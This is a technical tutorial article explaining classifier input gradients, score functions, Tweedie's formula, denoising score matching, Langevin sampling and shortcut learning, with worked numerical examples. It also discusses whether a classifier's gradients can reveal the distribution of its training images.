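# What the input gradients of a classifier reveal about its learned data distribution

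## Classifiers, input gradients and distributions over images

An image classifier is a function, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as cow, horse and dog. Its input gradient is the derivative of one of its outputs with respect to the picture. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which that output would rise or fall if the pixel became slightly brighter. Engineers train classifiers only to get the class right, but the input gradients of some classifiers look to people like parts of the object. Researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients. Repeatedly changing a picture along such a gradient can turn random static into a recognisable cow. Several research groups have proposed that this happens because the gradient carries information about which images are common and which are rare in the training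 data.

### From an image to probabilities

To a computer an image is an array of numbers, written x below, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey picture and three for a colour one. The network turns x into one real number for each class, the logit of that class, written f_y(x) for class y. Logits can be negative or larger than one, and they need not add up to anything. A formula called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

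$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f_y(x))}{\sum_k \exp(f_k(x))}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum of the terms makes them add up to one. Suppose a photograph produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for cow, horse and dog. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding a constant to every logit therefore doesn't change the usual training loss, the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Adding a constant does change the log-sum-exp of the logits, which is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. The log-sum-exp is log 11.11, or 2.41, for the smaller logits and 102.41 for the larger ones. The log-probability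 of a class is its logit minus the log-sum-exp.

### Three input gradients

Papers use the phrase "input gradient" for at least three quantities. The logit gradient is the derivative of one class's logit. The class-probability gradient is the derivative of the logarithm of one class's probability. There is also the gradient of the log-sum-exp, which belongs to no single class; it equals the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. A single identity ties them together:

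$$\nabla_x f_y(x) = \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) + \nabla_x \log \sum_k \exp(f_k(x))$$

A class's logit gradient and its class-probability gradient can have opposite signs. Suppose that brightening one pixel of the photograph above raises the cow logit at a rate of 2 and the horse logit at a rate of 1, and lowers the dog logit at a rate of 1. The log-sum-exp then rises at a rate of 1.49, and subtracting this from each logit gradient gives the class-probability gradients. The one for horse is negative, although the horse logit gradient is positive.

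| Class | Probability | Logit gradient | Class-probability gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.665 | 2 | 0.51 |
| Horse | 0.245 | 1 | −0.49 |
| Dog | 0.090 | −1 | −2.49 |

Brightening this pixel raises the horse logit but makes "horse" less probable, because the cow logit rises faster. Reading the horse logit's gradient as a map of the evidence for "horse" therefore gives the wrong sign for this pixel.

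Many maps of important pixels nevertheless use the logit gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed this gradient for a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and used its absolute value at each pixel to measure how much that pixel mattered. They also produced a picture for each class by starting from a blank image and following the gradient to increase the logit, with a penalty on large pixel values. They chose the logit over the probability because a class's probability can rise merely because the other logits fall. When they tried raising the probability, the pictures were less striking.

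The class-probability gradient, with its sign reversed, is the gradient of the training loss. For this reason, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) stress the difference between it and the logit gradient in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. In image generation, the class-probability gradient is mainly used for guidance. Adding it to the update of a diffusion model (an image generator that gradually removes noise) steers the result towards a chosen class, if the classifier has learned to handle noisy images (*Generative Models*, 2026).

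Fewer researchers have used the gradient of the log-sum-exp. *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) used it to generate images from classifiers trained for the purpose, and used its length to flag inputs unlike the training data.

### Densities, and why most arrays have almost none

A probability density over images is a function p(x) that is never negative and integrates to one over all possible arrays. It is high where images from some source, such as a photo collection, tend to fall.

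Most arrays of pixel values look nothing like photographs. If a computer picks every value at random, the result is static, and in practice no number of attempts would change that. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to estimate the log-probability of ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. For photographs held back from training, the negative log-probability averaged 3.36 bits for each number in the array. If all arrays were equally likely, it would be 8 bits, one for each binary digit of a brightness value. The lower figure is equivalent to each number having about ten possible levels instead of 256. A 64 by 64 image has at least 4,096 such numbers, so the total difference is some 19,000 bits. Very roughly, then, one array in 2^19,000 resembles a photograph.

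Guth and colleagues found that densely textured photographs are far less probable than sparse ones, so a low density does not by itself mean that an array is unrealistic. They also found that the number of directions in which an image can vary without becoming improbable differs greatly between images. These measurements suggest that the distribution is more complicated than the popular simplification in which realistic images lie on a thin surface, a "manifold", inside the space of all arrays.

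### The score, and what it means to sample

The awkward part of the definition is "integrates to one". A network can easily output a positive number for every array, but turning those numbers into a density means dividing by their integral over all arrays, the normalising constant, and for images nobody can compute that integral directly. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the usual way round it. Take the logarithm of the density and differentiate with respect to x: the constant does not depend on x, so it vanishes. What remains is the score,

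$$s(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

and it points towards more probable inputs. (Simonyan and colleagues call the logit a "class score", which is an unrelated use of the word.)

If an image is a single pixel whose brightness follows a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the score at brightness b is (100 − b)/400. At 140 the score is −0.1, which means a slightly darker pixel would be more likely. At 100 it is zero. For a larger image, the score has one number per pixel, and each number depends on all the other pixels, because a dark spot is likely in an eye but unlikely in a clear sky.

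In principle the score determines the density, because integrating the score along a path from one image to another gives the difference between their log-densities. In practice there may be no data along the path from which to learn the score. Guth and colleagues give an example with two well-separated groups of points, where a network learned the score accurately within each group but got the relative probability of the two groups wrong. Most current methods learn scores by training a network to remove noise, which works because of an identity called Tweedie's formula.

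To sample from a density is to draw images in such a way that each kind turns up as often as the density prescribes. Climbing along the score does not do this. It ends at a local peak and stays there. Langevin sampling takes the same small uphill steps but adds fresh random noise ε at each one, with a step size η:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \eta\, s(x_n) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\varepsilon_n$$

With small enough steps and enough time, the images the walk visits are distributed according to p(x). This can take a very long time because the walk rarely crosses the empty regions between separate clusters of images. Simonyan and colleagues produced their class pictures by climbing without noise. Even if we read the logits as log-densities, these pictures show peaks of the density, which need not look like typical members of the class.

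### Probabilities of classes and probabilities of images

For a clear photograph of a cow, the probability of the class given the image, p(cow | image), is close to one. The density of the image given the class, p(image | cow), is the density of that exact pixel array among cow photographs, and it is tiny, as it is for every individual photograph. The marginal density, p(image), is the density of the same array among photographs of any kind.

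The class frequency p(cow) is the share of cow photographs in the collection. Textbooks on classification often call this share "the prior", while people who work on denoising and image restoration use the same word for p(image). The learned data distribution, or prior, that a classifier's gradients might reveal is a distribution over images, not a table of class frequencies. The two are related, though, because doubling the number of cow photographs in a collection raises p(cow) and also makes every cow-like array more probable.

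Bayes' rule connects all of these. In logarithms, log p(x | y) equals log p(y | x) plus log p(x) minus log p(y). Differentiating with respect to the image removes the class frequency, which does not depend on x:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) + \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

Guidance relies on exactly this sum. The diffusion model contributes the score of the images, and the classifier contributes only the class-probability gradient.

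A discriminative model estimates p(y | x), while a generative model estimates p(x) or p(x | y) well enough to sample new images from it. The discriminative task requires less, because the model can use any feature that separates the classes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates the difference with a picture of a cat whose fur has been replaced by elephant skin, which standard networks label an elephant. Texture separates the classes well enough in ordinary photographs, and training did not require the networks to learn which textures and outlines belong together.

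### Spurious features, shortcuts and misgeneralisation

Most photographed cows are standing on grass. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave pictures of cows to a commercial image tagger. For a cow on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one picture of cows on a beach, its top five labels were all about water, shore or the absence of people. For another beach picture, its closest label was "mammal".

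Grass is a spurious feature here because it correlates with the class in the training data but is not part of what "cow" means. A decision rule that relies on grass is a shortcut. It works on data like the training data, so an ordinary test set from the same source will not expose it. Misgeneralisation is the confident, systematic failure of such a rule on new data, so a hesitant mistake on a blurred photograph does not count. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

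A few beach pictures are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues also measured the effect of new surroundings, using automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. The kinds of animals stayed the same and only the camera sites changed. A classifier got 19.06% of images wrong at sites it had been trained on and 41.04% at new ones. When they cropped the images to the animals, the error still rose from 8.14% to 19.56%, which suggests that the background doesn't explain the whole difference. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between sites, and cropping doesn't remove all of those differences.

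Researchers have not settled on a formal definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes this and lists rival criteria, including that the feature has no causal link to the label and that small changes to the input easily disturb it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a more precise definition, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the answer beyond what the core part provides during training, but adds none once the model is in use. Under a strict reading, if the animal's shape determined the label in every training photograph, grass would add nothing and so would not count as spurious, however heavily a network relied on it. The looser wording, about what the class means, avoids this problem but relies on human judgement to decide what "means"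 covers.

Discriminative training seems to encourage shortcuts. The usual explanation, given in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), is that once a spurious feature is enough to classify most training examples correctly and confidently, their loss is nearly flat and does little to make the network learn the core features. The network then overfits the minority of examples where the spurious feature does not help. The network's architecture also matters. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple fully connected network on images of stars and moons that always appeared in particular corners, and it learned to classify them by location instead of shape. A convolutional network could not have used that shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

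### The question

The gradients of a model trained only to estimate p(class | image) may reveal nothing about p(image). In Bayes' rule, the score of the images, ∇ log p(image), is the term that classification leaves out. The common level of the logits might contain this information, but it has no effect on the training loss.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite expectation in *Discriminative Score Function*. A classifier works on photographs it was not trained on, which suggests that it retains some information about what photographs are like, beyond their labels. They used an ordinary ImageNet classifier, without any retraining, to generate images from noise. The analogue clocks in these images repeatedly showed ten past ten, the time advertisers prefer when photographing clocks. Recognising a clock does not depend on the time it shows, so this detail probably came from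 the training photographs.

Their method uses the gradient of a loss with respect to the network's weights, rather than following any of the three input gradients. It changes the image so that minus this gradient, the direction in which a training step would move the weights, lines up with the weights. Lee and colleagues also warn that the pictures may exaggerate spurious correlations and do not completely describe the data. The clocks are decent evidence that a classifier's weights retain something about the training photographs, but they do not establish that its input gradient is the score of any distribution.

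## How removing noise yields the score of the data

A denoiser is a network that takes an image with Gaussian noise added and estimates the clean image. If its mean squared error is as low as possible, then its output minus its input, divided by the variance of the noise, is exactly the score of the distribution of noisy images. This identity is called Tweedie's formula.

### Deriving the formula

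Let x be a clean image from the density p(x), and let y = x + n, where n is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every pixel. The denoiser receives only y. Many clean images could have produced the same y, so no denoiser can always recover x. The estimate with the least mean squared error is the average of these images, weighted by their probability given y. This average is the posterior mean, E[x | y].

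The noisy images have a density of their own, which is p(x) blurred by the bell curve g of the noise:

$$p_\sigma(y) = \int g(y - x)\, p(x)\, dx$$

Now differentiate with respect to y. The gradient of the bell curve is the bell curve itself times (x − y)/σ², so

$$\nabla p_\sigma(y) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \int (x - y)\, g(y - x)\, p(x)\, dx$$

Divide both sides by p_σ(y). The left side becomes the gradient of log p_σ(y). On the right, g(y − x) p(x) / p_σ(y) is p(x | y) by Bayes' rule, so the integral becomes the average of x − y over the candidates, which is E[x | y] − y. Rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

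$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] = y + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(y)$$

The score does not depend on the normalising constant of p(x). Multiplying p(x) by any constant multiplies both p_σ(y) and its gradient by the same constant, which cancels when the gradient is divided by p_σ(y).

*Stochastic Solutions for Linear Inverse Problems* (Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2021) gives this proof and points out that the density in the formula is that of the noisy images, not of the clean ones. It also notes that the formula reaches the best estimate in a single step of exactly this length, at any noise level, although it resembles one step of hill-climbing.

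Herbert Robbins published the formula for single numbers in 1956 and credited it to Maurice Tweedie. Miyasawa published it independently in 1961, as *Physics Matters in PnP* (2026) and other recent papers acknowledge. Statisticians first valued the formula for correcting estimates, not for working with images. When someone makes many estimates, the highest few are probably too high, and *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines how well the formula corrects them. The correction is useful because it requires only the density of the available noisy observations, not that of the unknown true values.

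### An example with two data points

Suppose that the data are single numbers, +1 or −1 with equal chance, and that the noise has σ = 0.5. The density of y then has two humps, centred near +1 and −1. Given y, the odds that the clean value was +1 rather than −1 are exp(2y/σ²). The posterior mean is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, which works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] = \tanh(y / \sigma^2)$$

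At y = 0.5 the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1. The two probabilities are 0.982 and 0.018, and the best estimate is their difference, 0.964. By Tweedie's formula the score is (0.964 − 0.5)/0.25 = 1.856. Differentiating the density directly gives the same number. The two bell curves have relative heights of 0.6065 and 0.0111, which add up to 0.6176. Their slopes, on the same scale, add up to 1.1464, and the score is 1.1464/0.6176 = 1.856.

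At y = 0 the best estimate is 0, a value that never occurs in the data, because the average of two equally likely answers minimises the expected squared error. For photographs, averaging several sharp candidates gives a blurred image. The score at y = 0 is also zero, although this is the lowest point between the humps rather than a peak.

### Learning a score without the normalising constant

Tweedie's formula turns a score into a denoiser. To go the other way and learn a score from examples, a network needs a training loss that somebody can compute. Hyvärinen (2005) supplied the first one in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*. He wanted to fit models whose normalising constant is out of reach, and proposed making the model's score s(x) as close as possible to the data's score:

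$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\, \| s(x) - \nabla \log p(x) \|^2$$

The model's score does not contain that constant. The data's score is unknown, which seems to make J useless. But expand the square. The term that contains only the data's score does not depend on the model, so training can ignore it. In the cross term, p(x) times the gradient of its logarithm is just the gradient of p(x), and integration by parts moves that derivative onto the model. What remains is

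$$J = \mathbb{E} \sum_i \left[ \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s_i^2 \right] + \text{constant}$$

This is an average over data points of quantities that depend only on the model.

In the earlier example of a single pixel, the brightness b has mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The model's score is m(100 − b), where m is still to be found. The derivative of the score is −m, and half the square of the score averages 200m², so the loss is 200m² − m. The loss is smallest at m = 1/400, which is the correct value. Hyvärinen showed that score matching and maximum likelihood give identical estimates for Gaussian data with any number of variables.

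The trouble is the sum of derivatives, one for each pixel. In a deep network its cost can grow with the square of the number of pixels, according to Lai and colleagues. Pascal Vincent removed this obstacle in 2011 with denoising score matching. Take a training image x, add Gaussian noise to get y, and train the network to predict (x − y)/σ², the scaled arrow from the noisy image back to the clean one:

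$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\, \left\| s(y) - \frac{x - y}{\sigma^2} \right\|^2$$

The network cannot predict this arrow exactly, because it does not receive x. It minimises squared error by returning the average arrow for the given y, which is the score of the noisy data, as the derivation of Tweedie's formula showed. In the two-point example at y = 0.5, the arrow is 2 when the clean value was +1 and −6 when it was −1. Weighted by 0.982 and 0.018, these average 1.856, although no single training example has that value as its target.

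Vincent proved that this loss and Hyvärinen's, applied to the noisy data, differ only by a term that does not depend on the network, so the same network minimises both. Computing this loss does not require the normalising constant, because the target depends only on the noise that the programmer added. Modern diffusion models usually predict the noise n, rescaled to unit variance. Lai and colleagues point out that the score is then minus the predicted noise divided by σ.

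The argument does not depend much on the noise being Gaussian. For any independent additive noise with a smooth density, the score of the noisy data is the score of the noise averaged over the clean candidates, as *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) sets out. Gaussian noise is special because its score is proportional to the difference between the clean image and the noisy one, so the average score and the average clean image carry the same information.

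### Why one noise level is not enough

A score learned by denoising belongs to the noisy data, and even infinite training data would not change that. The obvious remedy is to use very little noise. In the two-point example it is easy to compute what happens at the same position, y = 0.5, as σ varies:

| σ | Best estimate of x | Score | Share of noisy points between −0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
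| 0.1 | 1.000 | 50 | about 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 0.5 | 0.964 | 1.856 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 0.462 | −0.038 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 0.124 | −0.094 | 3.5% |

When σ is 1 or more, the two humps merge into one around zero, and the score at 0.5 points towards zero, away from the data at +1. When σ is 0.1, the score there points strongly towards +1, but almost no noisy training points land between the humps, so a network would have almost nothing to learn the score from in that region.

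The score in the middle also shows how common each value is. If +1 made up 80% of the data instead of half, the score at y = 1 with σ = 0.5 would change from −0.0027 to −0.0007, which is too small a difference to affect training noticeably. At y = 0 it would change from 0 to 2.4. If no samples fall in the gap, the network cannot learn these proportions, which is what went wrong in the two-group example of Guth and colleagues.

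Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, met these problems in practice, along with a more basic one. If photographs lie on a thin surface inside the space of all arrays, the clean data have no density in that space and hence no score, just as the two points +1 and −1 have none without added noise. When Song and Ermon trained a network with a version of Hyvärinen's loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the loss fluctuated without settling. It converged when they added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which people can barely see.

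Such weak noise still leaves the gaps empty. Song and Ermon also tested Langevin sampling on a mixture of two distant Gaussian clusters, which held one fifth and four fifths of the probability. They used the exact score to rule out errors from learning. The samples still had the wrong proportions because the sampler rarely crosses the gap between the clusters.

### Annealed Langevin sampling

Their solution was to train one network on many noise levels, with σ as an extra input, and to lower the noise gradually during sampling. For images they used ten levels from σ = 1 to σ = 0.01, each about 1.7 times smaller than the one before. Sampling starts from random pixel values and takes 100 Langevin steps with the score for σ = 1. The result is the starting point for 100 steps at the next level, and so on to the last. These are ordinary Langevin steps, except that the step size η is proportional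 to σ², falling from 0.1 at the first level to 0.00001 at the last. Scores grow roughly as 1/σ when the noise shrinks, so this scaling keeps the balance between the uphill move and the random move about the same at every level.

At high noise the clusters overlap and the walk moves freely between them, so this stage determines how many samples end up in each. The later, lower noise levels add detail. On the two-cluster test, the annealed version recovered the proportions that plain Langevin sampling got wrong. On CIFAR-10, it produced images that matched or beat most generators of 2019 on the usual quality scores. A network trained only at σ = 0.01 and sampled without annealing failed to produce reasonable images.

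*A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (Hyvärinen, 2024) proposes a method that may deal with the bias using less computation. It uses a single noise level, and each iteration adds noise to the current sample and then applies half of the denoiser's correction. Hyvärinen proved that one iteration, starting from the correct distribution, agrees closely with a Langevin step that uses the clean score. This guarantee is limited, and his tests used Gaussian data and mixtures of a few Gaussians, so it is unclear whether the method works on the separated clusters of real images.

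### Drawing images from a network trained only to denoise

Song and Ermon built their network to generate images, whereas Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli started from a convolutional denoiser, trained to minimise squared error on small patches of photographs or on handwritten digits. The denoiser was "blind", meaning that it wasn't given the amount of noise in an image. Its layers had no additive constants, so multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. In earlier experiments this design had helped denoisers handle noise levels outside their training range.

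Tweedie's formula makes the difference between such a network's output and its input, the residual, proportional to a score. Because the network is blind, it covers a whole family of densities p_σ at once, and the image it receives determines which one applies. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli's procedure exploits both facts:

1. Start from an array of random static.
2. Run the denoiser and compute the residual. Its typical size per pixel is an estimate of how much noise remains.
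3. Move the image a fraction h of the way along the residual. The fraction is 1% at first and reaches about a quarter by the 35th step.
4. Add a little fresh noise, always less than the denoiser has just removed.
5. Repeat until the estimated noise falls below 0.01.

The first steps fix the coarse layout, since at high noise the density is too blurred to contain finer detail. Edges and textures appear as the noise falls. The procedure needs no preset schedule of noise levels, because the residual determines the size of each step and the amount of fresh noise. Without fresh noise, it needed about 35 steps for a 40 by 40 patch, compared with the 1,000 that Song and Ermon used for 32 by 32 images.

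The comparison makes the faster method look somewhat better than it is. Langevin sampling is guaranteed to draw samples in the correct proportions, given enough small steps. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli describe their procedure as a climb to a probable image and offer no such guarantee. Their step sizes also assume that the denoiser removes the noise perfectly. The procedure still converged reliably with their network, but they do not promise that it will with others.

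Success on tasks the network was not trained for would be better evidence that the denoiser contains a useful prior than good-looking patches. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli modified the climb so that the image had to agree with some given measurements, and used the same denoiser, without retraining, to fill in missing regions, sharpen blurred pictures and enlarge small ones. For pictures shrunk fourfold in each direction, a single result scored 29.5 decibels on a standard measure of pixel accuracy, slightly below two rival methods at 30.0 and 30.2. The average of ten results scored higher than both, at 31.2, but looked blurrier. As in the two-point example, squared error favours the average of the candidates over any one of them. On a second set of pictures, each result took about 9 seconds, while the rival methods took 20 minutes or more.

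This result is the model for asking what a classifier has learned about images. Engineers trained a network to remove noise, and its outputs turned out to determine a distribution that they had not trained it to represent. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli suspect that networks trained for other tasks also contain detailed knowledge of what images are like. They chose denoising because the relation between the network's function and the prior is explicit in that case. In a 2020 version of the work, *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser*, they also proposed using the generated images to inspect the prior and find out how much of it comes from the architecture and training procedure rather than from the photographs.

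### Ideal denoisers and trained ones

Recent works present the mathematics as settled. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) states Tweedie's formula as a theorem and interprets it as a gradient-ascent step on the log-density of the noisy data. Lai and colleagues present Vincent's result the same way and add a second-order formula that uses the derivative of the score to calculate the remaining uncertainty about the clean image. The survey *Image Modeling* (2026) uses Tweedie's formula to connect older and newer methods of image processing. Researchers used to write a prior by hand, such as a penalty on rough images, but now they train a denoiser and use its residual to obtain the prior's gradient.

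These theorems all concern the best possible denoiser, which a trained network only approximates. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) states that its network's residual would equal σ² times the score if the network were optimal. For the actual network, the paper claims only that the residual gives a useful local estimate of the score, because the residuals at different images need not form the gradient of a single density.

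A network that minimises the loss exactly on its finite training set learns the score of the training images blurred by noise, so sampling from it only reproduces those images. If the training set consisted of two photographs, the ideal denoiser would be the tanh function from the two-point example, and sampling from it would return one photograph or the other. To produce new images, a network has to deviate from this optimum, and only some deviations help.

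Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, shows the transition from memorization to generalization with points on a circle. A diffusion model trained on two points learned a score field that led back to those points. With nine points, the field also led to places with no training point. With a thousand, it led to a continuous ring close to the circle the points came from. Pham found a similar progression for images, including CIFAR-10. As the training set grew, the models went from copying training images to generating new ones. Larger networks needed more images before they stopped copying. The distribution that a denoiser reveals therefore depends on the size of the network, the size of the training set, and the source of the images.

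## What a classifier's gradient fixes about the data and what it leaves free

Tweedie's formula relates a denoiser's residual to a score, but no comparable theorem covers a classifier trained only on labels. If we define the classifier's logits to be log-densities, their gradients are scores of some distribution, but the training loss leaves much of that distribution undetermined. This is because labels constrain only how the classes differ, not what they have in common.

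### Logits as log-densities

From here on c stands for the class, since y now means a noisy image. Grathwohl and colleagues proposed reading the logits of any classifier as a joint density of images and classes:

$$p(x, c) = \frac{\exp(f_c(x))}{Z}$$

Z is a normalising constant, the same for every image and class. Summing p(x, c) over the classes gives p(x), so the log-sum-exp of the logits is log p(x) plus a constant. Dividing p(x, c) by p(x) cancels Z and returns the softmax, so this interpretation of the logits is consistent with every prediction the classifier makes.

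Under this interpretation, the logit gradient is the score of p(x | c), because the class frequency drops out of the derivative. The gradient of the log-sum-exp is the score of p(x), and the class-probability gradient is the difference between the two.

A classifier's logits define a density over inputs as long as their exponentials have a finite integral. When pixel values are confined to a fixed range, any continuous network meets this condition, even an untrained one with random weights. The existence of a density is therefore no evidence that it resembles the data.

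### Adding the same function to every logit

Adding a constant to all the logits leaves the softmax unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the added amount can vary from image to image. Take any function g(x) that returns one number per image, and define new logits

$$\tilde f_c(x) = f_c(x) + g(x)$$

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The predictions, the loss and the class-probability gradients therefore stay the same. But every logit gradient changes by ∇g(x), and g can be any differentiable function.

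At the pixel from the cow photograph, the logit gradients were 2 for cow, 1 for horse and −1 for dog. If we add g to every logit, and g falls at a rate of 3 as that pixel brightens, the gradients become −1, −2 and −4. The gradient of the log-sum-exp also drops by 3, from 1.49 to −1.51, so subtracting it gives the same class-probability gradients as before: 0.51, −0.49 and −2.49. A map of the cow logit's gradient would now show this pixel as evidence against a cow, although the classifier's behaviour is identical. Adding g multiplies the density p(x, c) by exp(g(x)) and renormalises it, so it can make any kind of image as common or as rare as we like.

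This also works on a full-sized network. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an image classifier altered so that all its logits depend strongly on the units at one corner of its last pooling layer. The test applied Grad-CAM, which turns gradients into a heatmap of important regions, to a picture with a soccer ball. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the logits were much the same for every class, while those computed from the softmax outputs did not change.

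Such a network would have to be built deliberately, but ordinary training does nothing to prevent a milder version. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), which reconstructs images from a classifier's logits, contrasts the common level of the logits with their scale. The loss depends on the scale, which affects the confidence of the prediction, but training does not push the common level to follow anything in the image. Grathwohl and colleagues call the common level an "extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits" and use it to store log p(x), which requires additional training.

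### Ripples too small for the loss to notice

Adding the same function of the input to every logit does not change the gradient of the class probabilities. But that gradient can be inaccurate even when the probabilities are nearly correct, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes.

Srinivas and Fleuret's second construction adds a small, rapid wave, ε sin(mx), to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε but can change its slope by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and the gradient at a pixel by up to 10. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one full wave would span about a sixth of the gap between two neighbouring levels of an ordinary image file. Srinivas and Fleuret add that a confident classifier's loss gradient is already close to zero, so even a slight disturbance left over from training can dominate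 it.

Adding a wave to the loss only sketches the problem, because the implied class probabilities no longer add up to one. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) constructs classifiers whose probabilities do add up to one but whose gradients are still wrong when the loss is nearly optimal. In the paper's numerical test, each input was 50 random numbers, and the true probability of class 1 rose smoothly from 0.2 to 0.8 with the first number, x₁. The classifier multiplied this probability by 1 + sin(nx₁)/n over part of its range and gave the remainder to the other class. As n went from 10 to 1,000, the excess of the average loss over the best achievable value fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the class-probability gradient stayed at about 0.34. With a wave of height 1/√n instead of 1/n, the excess loss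 still shrank, but the gradient error grew from about 4 to about 300.

Sahu and colleagues proved that such classifiers exist for practically any problem in which the label is not always certain. Their remedy is to require the classifier's probabilities to be about as smooth as the true ones. An excess loss of ε² then limits the squared gradient error to roughly the number of pixels times ε. They showed that this slow rate cannot be improved, so reducing the squared error tenfold can require reducing the excess loss a hundredfold. Adding noise to the images helps because it blurs the data, making the true class probabilities smooth. But noise doesn't force a network to be smooth, and Sahu and colleagues concede that typical deep classifiers may violate some of the conditions they assume.

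A classifier's gradients can be wrong even when nobody has deliberately added a ripple. Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation*, trained a classifier on points from two interlocking crescents, one per class, for which they could compute the exact gradient. After training with cross-entropy, the average distance between the classifier's gradient and the exact one was 0.19 for one crescent and 0.18 for the other. With an extra loss term that targets the gradient itself, it was 0.05 for both. These averages cover the whole plotted area, including places with few points, where cross-entropy barely constrains the gradient.

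### What Bayes' rule determines

Suppose now that the classifier is ideal, so that its probabilities are exactly right everywhere and there are no ripples. By Bayes' rule, its class-probability gradient at a noisy image y is the score of p(y | c) minus the score of p(y), and Tweedie's formula applies to each. The score of p(y) belongs to the usual denoiser, and the score of p(y | c) to a conditional denoiser, which receives the class label as well. In the subtraction the noisy image itself cancels:

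$$\nabla_y \log p(c \mid y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid y, c] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid y]}{\sigma^2}$$

*Classification-Denoising Networks* (Thiry and Guth, 2024) uses this identity to explain adversarial gradients, the directions in which a tiny change to an image misleads a classifier. The class-probability gradient shows how a denoiser's output would change if it were given the class. For a noisy picture that is plainly a cow, the label "cow" adds nothing, so the gradient is close to zero. If the contradictory label "horse" still changes the denoised image slightly at a very low noise level, dividing that change by σ² gives a large gradient, and the classifier is easy to fool. A classifier that resists such attacks therefore corresponds to a conditional denoiser whose output changes little when it is given a label that contradicts a nearly clean image.

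Designers of image generators use the identity in the other direction. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, steer a diffusion model towards a class without a classifier, by subtracting the output of an unconditional denoiser from that of a conditional one. If both denoisers were exact, the difference would be the gradient of a classifier. Ho and Salimans note that for trained networks, the difference need not be the gradient of any classifier.

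*No Training, No Problem* (2024) proves that the overall score, the score of p(x), is the average of the class scores, each weighted by the probability of its class given the input. It follows that the class-probability gradients, weighted the same way, sum to zero. For the pixel in the cow photograph, 0.665 × 0.51 − 0.245 × 0.49 − 0.090 × 2.49 is zero, apart from rounding. A classifier with a thousand classes therefore supplies 999 independent gradients for a thousand class scores. These gradients determine every difference between two class scores, but recovering the scores themselves requires one more vector at each image, which could be the overall score or the score of any single class.

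### Different data, same ideal classifier

The missing piece is not something a better classifier could recover. Take any positive function h(x), multiply the density of every class by it, and renormalise:

$$p'(x \mid c) = \frac{h(x)\, p(x \mid c)}{A_c}, \qquad p'(c) = \frac{A_c}{A}\, p(c)$$

Here A_c is the average of h over images of class c, and A is its average over all images. The new joint density is h(x) p(x, c)/A. At a given image, h(x)/A is the same factor for every class, so p(c | x) is unchanged at every image. This corresponds to the earlier common shift of the logits, with h = exp(g), except that here the data distribution changes while the classifier is fixed.

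The class frequencies have to be adjusted because h can favour one class. For example, a collection might contain 100 daytime photographs, 60 of cows and 40 of horses, and 100 night photographs, 20 of cows and 80 of horses. If we discard half the night photographs at random, cows go from 40% of the collection to 47%, but the odds of cow versus horse for any particular photograph don't change. The ideal classifier therefore stays the same, and we can't tell from its outputs or its class-probability gradients that night photographs have become rarer.

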